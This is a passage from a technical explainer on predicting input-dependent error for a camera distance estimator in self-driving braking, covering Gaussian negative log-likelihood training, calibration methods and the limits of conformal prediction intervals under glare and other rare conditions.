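| Quantisation | More bits reduce it | Little effect | Helps if its errors are independent | Can teach the network to ignore false edges |
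| Occlusion | No effect | Reveals the hidden area if the new line of sight is clear | Helps only if its signal gets past the obstacle | Improve guesses about the hidden part of an object |
| Glare | Coatings and hoods reduce stray light; a larger charge capacity prevents saturation | Helps if it keeps the sun off the lens | Radar does not depend on visible light | Reduce errors due to inexperience but cannot restore saturated areas |
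| Missing texture | Lower noise helps unless the surface is completely blank | Can bring edges or markings into view | A laser scanner can measure distance without texture | Help the network use edges and context |

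## Predicting the size of the error from the image

Even with a lens hood and a good sensor, the example camera will sometimes face a low sun. The standard error is then 2 m rather than 0.2 m, and the braking system needs that information. A neural network can learn to predict the standard error from the image, even though nobody can label the training images with it. The only labels the network needs are the true distances, which a laser scanner can measure.

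### Learning the variance from the errors

For each image, the network outputs an estimate *f*(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). Together they define a Gaussian distribution for the true distance. Training adjusts the network so that these distributions give a high probability to the distances that actually occurred. In practice, the training program minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. For one image with error *e* it is, apart from a constant,

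*L* = *e*²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Dividing the squared error by σ² means that a large error adds less to the loss if the predicted variance is also large. As in the multi-task loss, the logarithm stops σ from growing without limit.

| Predicted σ | Loss if the error is 0.2 m | Loss if the error is 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | −1.1 | 48.4 |
| 2 m | 0.7 | 1.2 |
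| 20 m | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In both columns, the loss is lowest where σ matches the error. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), a paper on training with unbalanced data, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to σ² as (σ² − *e*²)/(2σ⁴), which is zero when σ² equals the squared error.

Unless the network memorises its training images, it has to give similar variances to similar glare frames, so it can't match each frame's individual error. Matching them would be of little use anyway, because a single error may be small by luck. The best value for the whole group is their mean squared error, which equals the error variance, 4 m² in glare, plus the squared bias if the estimate is biased.

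Understating the uncertainty raises the average loss more than overstating it by the same factor. When the true standard error is 2 m, predicting 1 m raises the average loss by 0.81, while predicting 4 m raises it by 0.32.

Kendall and Gal had their network output *s* = log σ² instead of the variance itself, which changes the loss to

*L* = ½ exp(−*s*) *e*² + ½ *s*

Any number is then a valid output, and the program never divides by zero. For the example camera, *s* would be about −3.2 in clear frames and 1.4 in glare.

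### How the variance affects the estimate

The predicted variance also affects how the network learns to estimate distance. Each image influences the estimate in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to *f*(*x*), *e*/σ². For an error *e* of 1 m, the slope is 25 if σ is 0.2 m and 0.25 if σ is 2 m, a hundred times less. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation and consider it an advantage because it can reduce the influence of wrong labels.

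A network with one constant σ gives every image the same weight, as in an ordinary least-squares fit. If 5% of the frames have glare and account for 84% of the total squared error, they have a large influence on training. Dividing each squared error by the correct variance for that image reduces their share to 5%.

The constant σ would settle at the 0.49 m calculated earlier, with an average loss of −0.22. Predicting the right σ for each frame lowers the average loss to −0.99, which makes the geometric mean of the probability density at the true distances about 2.2 times as high.

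### Kendall and Gal's experiments

In 2017, Kendall and Gal tested their method on assigning a class to every pixel and on estimating every pixel's depth from a single image. For depth, they used a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian because it usually worked better. This replaces the squared error in the loss with the absolute error. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network 50 times on each image with random parts switched off and measured how much the outputs differed.

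| Test | Basic network | With aleatoric | With epistemic | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (CamVid), overlap with true regions, % | 67.1 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Indoor scenes (NYUv2), overlap with true regions, % | 36.5 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Depth (Make3D), mean relative error | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
| Depth (Make3D), root-mean-square error, m | 3.92 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.08 |

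The accuracy gains were small. The largest was an 11% fall in relative depth error on Make3D, but root-mean-square error, which depends more on the biggest errors, did not fall. This may be because the loss gives difficult pixels less weight. The predicted aleatoric uncertainty was high in plausible places, including distant points, reflective surfaces and the borders where one object hides another.

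Kendall and Gal also varied the amount of training data and tested the depth networks on a different data set.

| Training images | Test images | Root-mean-square error, m | Mean aleatoric variance | Mean epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
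| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

When the network trained on all of Make3D, a dataset of outdoor scenes, was tested on the indoor scenes of NYUv2, its mean aleatoric variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461, while its epistemic variance rose by 75%. Part of the fall in aleatoric variance may have been justified, because distances in rooms are shorter. Without the network's errors on NYUv2, we cannot tell how far off the aleatoric variance was.

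The same could happen with a kind of glare that the network has never seen. Suppose that all the glare in the training images came from the sun in the sky, and the car now meets the sun's reflection on a wet road. The predicted σ might stay at 0.2 m while the typical error is 3 m. An error of fifteen times σ is practically impossible under a Gaussian. An epistemic estimate would be more likely to rise, but it was slow to compute. On the hardware of the time, the basic network took 150 ms per image, so 50 runs could take 7.5 seconds.

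### When the variance grows instead of the estimate improving

The loss treats an error the same way whether it comes from missing information or from something the network has yet to learn. With training, the earlier network that is new to glare could reduce its typical glare error from 3 m to 2 m, but it first learns to predict σ = 3 m for these frames. For the same error, the gradient on the estimate is then 225 times smaller in a glare frame than in a clear frame with σ = 0.2 m, so the network may never reach the 2 m error.

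Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a sine curve and very little noise. A network trained on squared error alone fitted the curve after 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian loss still fitted it poorly after 10 million. The second network at first predicted roughly a straight line, with a variance large enough to cover the misfit. Where it started to follow the curve, the variance shrank and those points gained weight, while the effective weight of a point in the badly fitted part fell to about a hundredth of its original value.

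Seitzer and colleagues also found that, when predicting how an object would slide, the network neglected the most important cases, those in which objects interacted.

β-NLL reduces the imbalance between clear and glare frames by multiplying each image's loss by σ^(2β), which training treats as a fixed weight. The gradient with respect to the estimate becomes *e*/σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 gives every image the same weight for learning the estimate. With β = 0.5, the ratio of a clear frame's gradient to a glare frame's drops from 100 to 10.

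With β = 0.5, the error on the sliding task fell by two thirds, from 0.0192 to 0.0064. For indoor depth estimation, the error fell by less than 2%, from 0.3854 to 0.3789, and the predicted distributions got worse, with the log-likelihood falling from −4.52 to −7.50.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not see this problem in tests on molecules, faces and tabular data. When they trained each network until its estimates stopped improving, the different losses gave similar accuracy. They suspect that other researchers often stop training too early, when the likelihood on validation data is best but the estimates are still poor. Stopping early cannot explain the problem on the sine curve, where the network was trained for 10 million updates. So the problem is real, but it seems to depend on the task and the network.

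Another precaution is to train the estimate before the variance. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, trained a network to separate images into surface colour, shading and highlights. The network learned only the separation for the first 55 passes through the data. Woo then gradually added the loss for the variance over the next 25.

### When the variance shrinks to zero

A large network can memorise its training data, including the noise. If its training errors shrink to 1 cm, the σ that minimises the loss on those images is also 1 cm, and the loss falls without limit as both approach zero. On a new clear frame, the error is still around 0.2 m, or twenty times the predicted σ.

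*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) describes training such networks as an ill-posed problem and uses regularisation, which penalises overly complex functions. Jordahn and colleagues object that tuning the penalties is often impractical for very large models. They instead leave the trained network unchanged and fit the variance on held-out data, using linear functions of the network's intermediate layers.

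The test used a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, with about 19,300 training images and 2,400 held-out images. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on new photographs; lower is better.

| Source of the variance | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Learned during training | 27.4 |
| Learned during training, then multiplied by one constant fitted on held-out data | 3.37 |
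| One constant for all images, fitted on held-out data | 3.43 |
| Jordahn and colleagues' method | 3.25 |

Multiplying the predicted variances by a constant solved most of the problem, so the network had learned which photographs were difficult but greatly underestimated the errors. Letting the variance depend on the image had a modest benefit, giving the true ages about 20% more probability density, on a geometric average, than a constant variance did. Errors in distance estimates differ far more between glare and clear weather, so the benefit there could be larger if the held-out images include glare.

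A weakness of fitting the variance afterwards is that a network trained only to estimate distance may discard information that would help predict the error, such as the brightness of the sky. Jordahn and colleagues therefore use the network's intermediate layers, which gave better variance estimates than the last layer in most of their tests.

Overfitting also affects Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs. *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis* (Galappaththige, Gottwald and colleagues, 2026) predicts uncertainty from the errors that remain in the training views. With few photographs, these errors are close to zero even if the reconstructed shape is wrong. The method therefore reverts to a preset maximum uncertainty for directions that no photograph covers. Across three data sets, the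 correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual colour error was 0.24 to 0.43, compared with at most 0.16 for the earlier methods tested.

### One Gaussian for two possible answers

The loss can give a misleading result even when training goes perfectly. For the pedestrian who may be behind a van, the best single Gaussian has a mean of 58 m, where there is nobody. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested a similar case on artificial data in which each output was equally likely to lie near either of two curves. Their ensemble of five networks predicted the average of the curves with a wide spread, and its negative log-likelihood was 0.81, compared with −0.79 for the true distribution.

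An energy-based model did much better, at −0.65. It scores every possible answer instead of predicting a mean and a variance, so it can represent two separate peaks, but finding the best answer requires a search for each input. The model also did not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier test with a gap in the training data, its result was 31.2, close to the ensemble's 36.4.

The ensemble's variance was still useful for ranking inputs by error. It was large where the curves were far apart, so it identified the inputs with large errors almost perfectly. A car could slow down when such a variance is large, but it could not use the variance to work out where the pedestrian might be.

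### Checking the variance over many images

The Gaussian loss compares each error only with its own predicted variance. In *f-Cal*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2022) argue that calibration is a property of many predictions together and should be part of training. Their method divides each error in a batch by its predicted standard deviation. If the predictions are right and the errors are Gaussian, the results follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method adds a penalty that grows as the results depart from this distribution. To make training more stable, it compares sums of more than 50 squared results with the distribution such sums should have.

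On depth estimation with KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car, the calibration error fell from 2.39 to 0.074 (both multiplied by 100), while the root-mean-square depth error rose by about 2%, from 2.850 to 2.911. Multiplying all the standard errors by one constant only reduced the calibration error to 2.36. The same correction removed most of the miscalibration in the age estimates, so it cannot be relied on for every task.

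Bhatt and colleagues also tested object detectors. On KITTI, in the examples they show, detectors trained with the ordinary loss gave very small uncertainties for partly hidden cars, and those trained with f-Cal gave larger ones. f-Cal reduced the calibration error from 0.304 to 0.162, but it also reduced detection accuracy from 54.5 to 51.9 out of 100. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, calibration improved with almost no change in accuracy. They attribute the loss of accuracy on KITTI to errors that are not really Gaussian. In a simulation, accuracy fell more when the true noise was less Gaussian.

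Calibration over a batch, like marginal coverage, can hide poor error estimates in glare. If the example camera's σ is half of what it should be in the 5% of frames with glare, the share of scaled errors below any given value changes by less than one percentage point across the whole batch. But only 68% of the errors in glare are within two predicted standard errors, instead of 95%.

### Does predicted uncertainty follow image damage?

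Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on deliberately damaged images in *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry*. Particle image velocimetry measures the flow of a liquid or gas by photographing tiny particles twice and calculating how far they have moved. One network estimated the movement, and a second, the variance network, learned to predict the size of the error from the images and that estimate. The researchers compared the variance network with the disagreement among four movement networks, and with the disagreement among one network's results for four rotated copies of the images. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error, which is 1 if ranking the points by either one gives the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

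| Damage | Variance network | Four networks | Rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test, no added noise | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Noise variance 5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise variance 10 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Blur test, no added blur | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Blur strength 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Blur strength 5 | 0.20 | −0.33 | 0.01 |

The variance network was the best of the three on undamaged images but lost most of its advantage as the damage increased. Under the heaviest noise, its intervals contained 83% of the true values, compared with 90% without added noise and a target of 95%. The intervals were still nearly wide enough overall, but they had become a poor guide to where in an image the predictions were wrong. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the two tests start from different correlations for undamaged images.

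Unfamiliar scenes caused a worse failure. On two scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, which was not in the training data, the variance network's intervals contained only 5% and 12% of the true values, compared with 57% and 67% for the intervals from the four networks. In the first scene, the variance network still ranked the errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, but its predicted errors were far too small. Kendall and Gal's depth results suggested this failure, and this experiment measured the actual errors.

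When Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues added noise to the images of a stereo system, the average disparity error rose from 1.01 to 5.50 pixels, but the predicted uncertainty became better at identifying the pixels with the largest errors. They measured this by removing pixels in order of predicted uncertainty and comparing the remaining error with the error left by a perfect ranking. The gap shrank from 0.159 to 0.099, and the calibration error also fell.

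Their network predicted a whole distribution of disparities and used a loss designed to reduce overconfidence, which may explain the better result. The choice of measure also matters, since the rank correlation in their stereo test was close to zero at every noise level. But the choice of measure is probably not the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' variance network also got worse on a measure based on removing uncertain points. Each system therefore has to be tested to see whether its predicted uncertainty follows noise.

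In Woo's image-separation network, predicted uncertainty correlated only weakly with error overall (0.131), but it was still useful. Removing the 75% of pixels with the highest predicted uncertainty reduced the mean squared error by 77%, while removing pixels at random brought no improvement. However, a car could rarely ignore three quarters of an image.

Woo's network predicted separate uncertainties for texture, lighting and highlights. The highlight uncertainty had a correlation of 0.67 with the highlight errors, so a specialised output can work much better than the overall figure suggests. This result may not apply to veiling glare, however, because glare arises in the lens or windscreen, while highlights are bright reflections in the scene.

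Woo also showed that a network can look better than it is when researchers split neighbouring frames of a video between the training and test sets, because the network has then practically seen the test images before. For three networks, the squared error in surface colour was roughly a third smaller with such a split than in a test on entirely new scenes. Recordings from a car have the same problem, because successive frames are nearly identical.

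A simpler approach is to measure the quality of the image directly. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty for Mobile Robot Object Detection*, Ronan, Wang and Wang (2025) drove a small robot car along a 2 m track towards a stop sign while varying the lighting, background and speed. They used the image's contrast, brightness and amount of edge detail, and the car's speed, to predict how much confidence the sign detector would lose. The typical prediction error was 0.045, compared with 0.054 for always guessing the average, so the four measures explained about 30% of the variance.

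Ronan and colleagues predicted the detector's confidence, not its errors. They also removed measurements at a few distances where the results were unusual, probably because of glare, so the test provides little evidence about glare, the condition that matters most for the example camera.

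## Why input-dependent uncertainty is harder to bound

To plan for a worst case, a braking system needs an error bound as well as a predicted standard error. Such bounds are harder to obtain when the uncertainty depends on the input. Suppose an engineer has a fixed number of images with known distances. If the errors have the same distribution for every image, the engineer can use these images to compute an interval that contains the true distance with 95% probability, whatever the camera sees. But if the distribution changes with the image in an unknown way, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for each image with intervals narrow enough to be useful.

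"The same distribution" is a slightly stronger condition than homoscedasticity, which only requires equal variances. Errors with equal variances can still differ in how often they are extreme.

### One number or a whole function

Bhatt and colleagues describe calibrating an ordinary sensor by holding the input fixed, taking many readings and fitting a distribution to them. If σ is the same for every image, the engineer doesn't need to hold the input fixed, because every error contributes to the same estimate. With *n* Gaussian errors, the relative uncertainty in σ is about 1/√(2*n*), so 1,000 images determine σ to within about 2%.

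A camera on the road almost never records the same image twice, so the engineer has about one error per image. If that error is 0.2 m and the errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero, the 95% confidence interval for σ(*x*) at that image runs from 0.09 m to 6.4 m. This interval includes both the clear-weather value of 0.2 m and the glare value of 2 m.

A network learns to predict a variance by pooling data from similar images. This works if σ(*x*) changes gradually between images that the network treats as similar. But when the sun emerges from behind a bridge, σ may rise tenfold in a thirtieth of a second, while the road ahead hardly changes. The network has to use the same limited data to learn which similarities matter.

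### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the labelled images and keep the other *n* images for calibration.
2. Run the network on the calibration images and record the size of each error, |*f*(*x*) − *y*|.
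3. Sort these sizes and take the one in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where α is the allowed share of misses. Call it *q*.
4. For each new image, give the interval *f*(*x*) ± *q*.

With 999 calibration images and α = 5%, *q* is the 950th smallest error. The guarantee requires the 999 images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new image's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. With 95% probability it is among the lowest 950, in which case the interval contains the true distance. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate one gets wide intervals.

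The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so any one set may give lower coverage. A formula in Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) implies that the miss rate stays below about 6.2% for 95% of calibration sets of this size.

Writing *C*(*x*) for the interval, the method guarantees marginal coverage:

P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α

This probability pools all images. Conditional coverage requires the same for each image:

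P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*) | *x*) ≥ 1 − α for almost every *x*

Split conformal intervals have the same width for every image, which is right if the errors don't depend on the image. Knowing *x* then doesn't help predict where the new error will rank, so the ranking argument holds for each image separately and the interval has conditional coverage too. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, describe the constant width as an assumption that the noise is homoscedastic.

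### What a pooled interval hides

Suppose again that 5% of the example camera's frames have glare and that the errors are Gaussian. With a large calibration set, split conformal prediction gives an interval of about ±0.51 m.

| Frames | Share of frames | Coverage of the pooled interval | Half-width needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 99% | 0.39 m |
| Glare | 5% | 20% | 3.9 m |
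| All | 100% | 95% | |

The coverage guarantee holds on average, but four fifths of the misses occur in glare. Excess coverage in clear frames, where the car hardly needs it, offsets the shortfall in glare.

Dewolf and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two equally common groups whose noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. An interval calibrated for 80% coverage contained every point in the quieter group but only 60% of those in the noisier one. They point out that a method can reach its target by doing well on the easy cases, which are often more common, and poorly on the difficult ones.

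### Why no method can cover every image

Vovk proved that no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. If a method guarantees conditional coverage of 1 − α for every possible distribution, then for almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly, its prediction set has infinite length with a probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 5%, the car would get a prediction set with no upper limit on the distance at least 95% of the time.

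Limiting the possible distances does not help much. If the system rounds distances to whole metres up to 250 m, it chooses among 250 classes. Vovk showed that in classification, the prediction set must include each class with probability at least 1 − α, so the set would usually contain almost the whole range.

The exception is an input that recurs, because an engineer can calibrate on its earlier occurrences alone. Pixel values are whole numbers, so any image could in principle recur exactly, but an image with millions of noisy pixels practically never does.

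Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved a closely related result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution, the length of its intervals is unlimited in every neighbourhood, however small, of any input that cannot recur.

Input-dependent uncertainty is harder to bound because a finite data set cannot rule out large errors in a small part of the input space. For example, if only one frame in a million belongs to some set of unusual images, a calibration set of 10,000 frames has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The calibration data will almost certainly look the same whether the camera is accurate or wildly wrong on those images, so the method will give the same intervals in both cases. To be right in both, it has to make the intervals for those images extremely wide. The same reasoning applies to every other small set of images,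 so the intervals must be extremely wide everywhere.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share *s* of the total. A simple way to meet it is to raise marginal coverage to 1 − α*s*, which is 99.75% when α and *s* are both 5%. Misses are then at most 0.25% of all inputs, so even if they all fall in one group, they are at most 5% of that group. For the example camera, split conformal prediction at 99.75% gives ±3.9 m in every frame, ten times what clear frames need.

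Barber and colleagues proved that no method can produce intervals that are essentially shorter on average than the shortest ones with this stricter marginal coverage. Those intervals may vary in width, so the limit is less severe than ±3.9 m. For the example camera, it averages about ±0.83 m, compared with ±0.57 m for someone who knew σ in each frame. The difference is moderate here because the errors are Gaussian and the groups are fairly large. It grows with smaller groups and heavier tails.

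Restricting the guarantee to groups of similar images doesn't necessarily help. A natural choice of group is all images within some distance of a central image, measured pixel by pixel. Barber and colleagues showed that if the data are assumed only to be exchangeable, the same limit applies to these groups when the images have more than about twice as many dimensions as there are data points. For a camera with two million pixels, the limit would apply to any data set of fewer than about a million images.

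These theorems cover every distribution, including those with constant noise, so they alone do not make input-dependent uncertainty harder to bound. It is harder to bound because engineers have less reason to assume it takes a simple form. A sensor's electronics do not respond to whether the lens faces a lorry or a tree, so an engineer has good reason to assume constant read noise, and a single interval then works for every image. The engineer has no comparably simple assumption for how the distance error varies with the position of the sun, dirt on the windscreen and the colour of the car ahead.

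Road scenes aren't chosen to make statistical methods fail, so errors may vary smoothly from one input to the next. If they do, some methods approach conditional coverage, as Lei and Wasserman proved for their own method. But their result applies as the amount of data grows without limit, and the data cannot fully confirm that errors vary smoothly.

### The worst conditions are rare

Split conformal prediction gives a finite interval only with at least (1 − α)/α calibration images. That is 19 images for 95% coverage, and 999,999 for a bound that the error may exceed once in a million frames.

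A car recording thirty frames a second collects a million frames in about nine hours. If 5% of them have glare, collecting a million glare frames takes about 185 hours. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the calibration set should contain perhaps one frame from each encounter with glare. A thousand cars that each encountered glare twice a day would then need 500 days to collect a million glare frames.

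Combinations of conditions are rarer still. About 500 of 10,000 calibration images have glare. If one in a hundred of those also shows a white lorry, only about five images remain, too few for even a 95% interval for that combination. Dewolf and colleagues note that data are often sparser where the noise is high.

Engineers can seek out bad conditions, for example by driving towards the sun on winter mornings. The sample then contains more glare than ordinary driving does. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) addresses this kind of mismatch by weighting the calibration data. The weights have to reflect how much more or less common each kind of image is on the road than in the sample. The method also assumes that the same image implies the same distribution of distances on the road as in the sample. Weighting cannot make up for a condition that is missing from the sample.

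Constant pixel noise is far easier to study. A one-megapixel camera with its lens covered records about a million noise values per picture, so a hundred pictures are enough to estimate how often one-in-a-million values occur.

### Tails, separate peaks and saturation

Even if σ were known exactly, it would not determine a bound, because the bound also depends on the shape of the error distribution. The table compares three symmetric distributions that all have a standard deviation of 2 m.

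| Shape of the errors in glare | Limit exceeded by 5% of errors | Limit exceeded by one error in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.9 m | 9.8 m |
| Laplace | 4.2 m | 20 m |
| Student's *t* with 3 degrees of freedom | 3.7 m | 150 m |

The three are hard to tell apart at the 95% level, where an engineer has plenty of data, but differ fifteenfold at the one-in-a-million level. Heavy tails cause the same problem when the noise is constant, but they are worse for input-dependent errors because the engineer has to learn the shape separately for each condition, often from few examples. The optical flow errors that Farnworth and colleagues measured had tails far heavier than a Gaussian's.

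*Flexible distribution-free conditional predictive bands using density estimators* (2019) notes that error distributions are also commonly asymmetric or have several peaks. In the earlier example, with a 1-in-20 chance of a pedestrian behind the van, an interval of 60 ± 0.97 m around the visible car contains the true distance with 90% probability. This interval has perfect conditional coverage at the 90% level but never includes the pedestrian. A 99% prediction set has to include distances near 20 m, where the pedestrian would be. It is most informative as two separate intervals, one around each peak. To cover a danger reliably, the allowed miss rate therefore has to be well below the probability of that danger.

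If the car ahead disappears into a saturated patch of the image, a car at 15 m or at 80 m could produce the same image. Any valid bound on the distance then has to cover most of the distances at which cars occur in such scenes, however accurate the camera is otherwise.

### Intervals that adapt to the image

One way to adapt the width is to divide each calibration error by the network's predicted standard error before ranking them. For a new image, the interval is the estimate plus or minus *q* times its predicted standard error. If the predicted standard errors are correct and the errors are Gaussian, *q* is 1.96, and the intervals are ±0.39 m in clear frames and ±3.9 m in glare, each with 95% coverage.

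Dewolf and colleagues worked out when such intervals have conditional coverage. It is enough that

*y* = μ(*x*) + σ(*x*)ε

where μ(*x*) is the expected distance and ε has the same distribution for every image. The network's predicted σ may even be wrong, as long as it is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because calibration corrects a common factor. But the intervals can fail if the errors are Gaussian in clear frames and heavy-tailed in glare, or if the network underestimates σ in glare only. Suppose it predicts 1 m in glare instead of 2 m. Calibration then raises *q* only from 1.96 to about 2.09, and coverage in glare is 70%.

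In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) do not assume a common shape. They train a model to predict two quantiles directly, such as the distances that the true value falls below 2.5% and 97.5% of the time, so the interval between them can be lopsided. The loss penalises low and high estimates unequally. For the upper quantile, the penalty per metre is 39 times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high.

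Calibration then measures how far each true value lies outside its predicted interval, with negative numbers for values inside. The method ranks these numbers, picks one as in split conformal prediction, and widens every interval by that amount at each end, or narrows it if the number is negative. On simulated data with varying noise, the intervals averaged 1.99 in length, compared with 2.91 for split conformal prediction and 2.86 for intervals scaled by predicted error. All three methods had about 91% coverage against a target of 90%.

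Romano and colleagues found that the coverage of uncorrected intervals from neural networks could fall well below the target, so calibration matters. But its guarantee is only marginal, and it applies the same correction to every image. If the network predicted ±0.4 m in clear frames and ±2 m in glare, calibration would widen every interval by only about 2 cm on each side. Overall coverage would reach 95%, but coverage in glare would be 69%.

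Min (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, separates three causes of poor conditional coverage. The first is error in the learned score, such as a wrong σ for glare. The second is the limited size of the calibration set. The third, which would remain even without the other two, is a mismatch between conditions, as when glare changes the shape of the errors. More calibration data therefore can't solve the whole problem.

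### Calibrating each condition separately

Vovk also gave a version of the method that calibrates each category on its own data and guarantees coverage within each. Calibrating clear and glare frames separately gives the example camera intervals of ±0.39 m for clear frames and ±3.9 m for glare frames, without a predicted σ. This avoids the impossibility results because, as Lei and Wasserman explain, a category has positive probability and supplies repeated observations, whereas a single image does not.

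The engineer has to name the categories in advance, and the car has to recognise them while driving. Suppose the camera's glare detector misses a fifth of the glare frames, both in calibration and on the road. The missed frames end up in the "clear" category, whose interval widens only slightly, to about ±0.41 m. That interval covers just 16% of the missed glare frames.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested weather-specific calibration on an object detector. The detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. They used conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction, to choose a threshold that would keep the expected share of missed objects at or below 20%. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, one threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog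 and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each condition, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Meeting the guarantee reduced the detector's usefulness far more at night. On the driving data set BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Like a very wide interval, that output satisfies the guarantee but gives the car little information, and it would be nearly useless for braking. The method also requires knowing the weather, and the camera-only estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

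### Guarantees between marginal and conditional coverage

In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) let groups overlap, so one image can count as glare, motorway and rain at once. Conditional coverage is equivalent to correct average coverage under every reweighting of the inputs, and their method guarantees coverage for a chosen family of reweightings. A family that weights all images equally gives marginal coverage, and a family with one reweighting per group gives coverage in each group.

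The basic version's coverage never falls below the target on average, but it may exceed the target by up to *G*/((*n* + 1)*p*), where *G* is the number of groups, *n* is the number of calibration images and *p* is the group's share of the images. With ten groups and 10,000 calibration images, coverage in a group that makes up 5% of images is between 95% and 97%. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the upper limit is above 100%, so the interval could be much wider than necessary. A randomised version reaches the target exactly. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups to depend on the true answer as well as the input, and its error limit also grows as a group becomes rarer.

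As *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out, the main practical difficulty with the method of Gibbs and colleagues is that the user must know in advance what kinds of change to expect. For example, an engineer who lists glare, rain and fog gets no specific protection against a cracked windscreen.

Other methods give more weight to calibration examples near the new input, which guarantees coverage on average over that neighbourhood. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) bounds coverage at a single input, but only if the outcomes satisfy regularity conditions near it. For images, both approaches depend on a similarity measure that puts frames with similar errors close together.

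Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, gives a guarantee that needs no groups and no assumptions beyond those for marginal coverage. For any share *s*, at most that share of inputs can have coverage below 1 − α/*s*. With α = 5%, at most 10% of images can have coverage below 50%, and at most 6.25% can have coverage below 20%. The pooled interval for the example camera comes close to this limit, since its coverage is about 20% in 5% of frames. For any share of 5% or less, the formula gives a coverage of zero or below, so the guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility results, but it also offers no protection in rare conditions. Colombo suggests estimating how much coverage varies between inputs. An engineer could at least use that estimate to tell when a good average hides large differences.

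### When physics supplies the function

Uncertainty that depends on the image can still be easy to bound if its form is known. For example, the formula for pixel noise has only two constants, and a bench test measures both. Vovk mentions a similar exception to the impossibility result, which is that useful intervals with conditional coverage exist if the data follow a linear model with Gaussian noise.

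Geometry helps bound the uncertainty from occlusion. A person hidden behind a van cannot be closer than the nearest point of the hidden area, so an autonomous car can plan for someone at that point without estimating a probability. In stereo vision, the brightness gradients determine how far pixel noise shifts a match.

Each of these arguments holds only where its model is accurate. The noise formula fails at saturation, and the formula for stereo matching fails on repeated patterns such as a picket fence. The estimate of the hidden area may be wrong if the system misjudges the van's position. Physical knowledge therefore works best for errors with a single, well-understood cause, but a neural network's distance error combines many causes.

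### When conditions change after calibration

All conformal guarantees assume that the calibration data represent future use in some specified way. If glare rises from 5% to 20% of frames in winter, the coverage of the pooled ±0.51 m interval falls from 95% to 83%. Separate intervals for clear and glare frames keep their coverage, because only the proportions have changed. They can lose it if glare itself changes. For example, if reflections from a wet road raise σ in glare to 3 m, the ±3.9 m interval covers only 81% of glare frames.

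Taylor and colleagues note that weather persists for minutes, so successive images are not random draws from the calibration data. A driver who faces a low sun for an hour gets 20% coverage throughout, no matter how high the average coverage is over the year.

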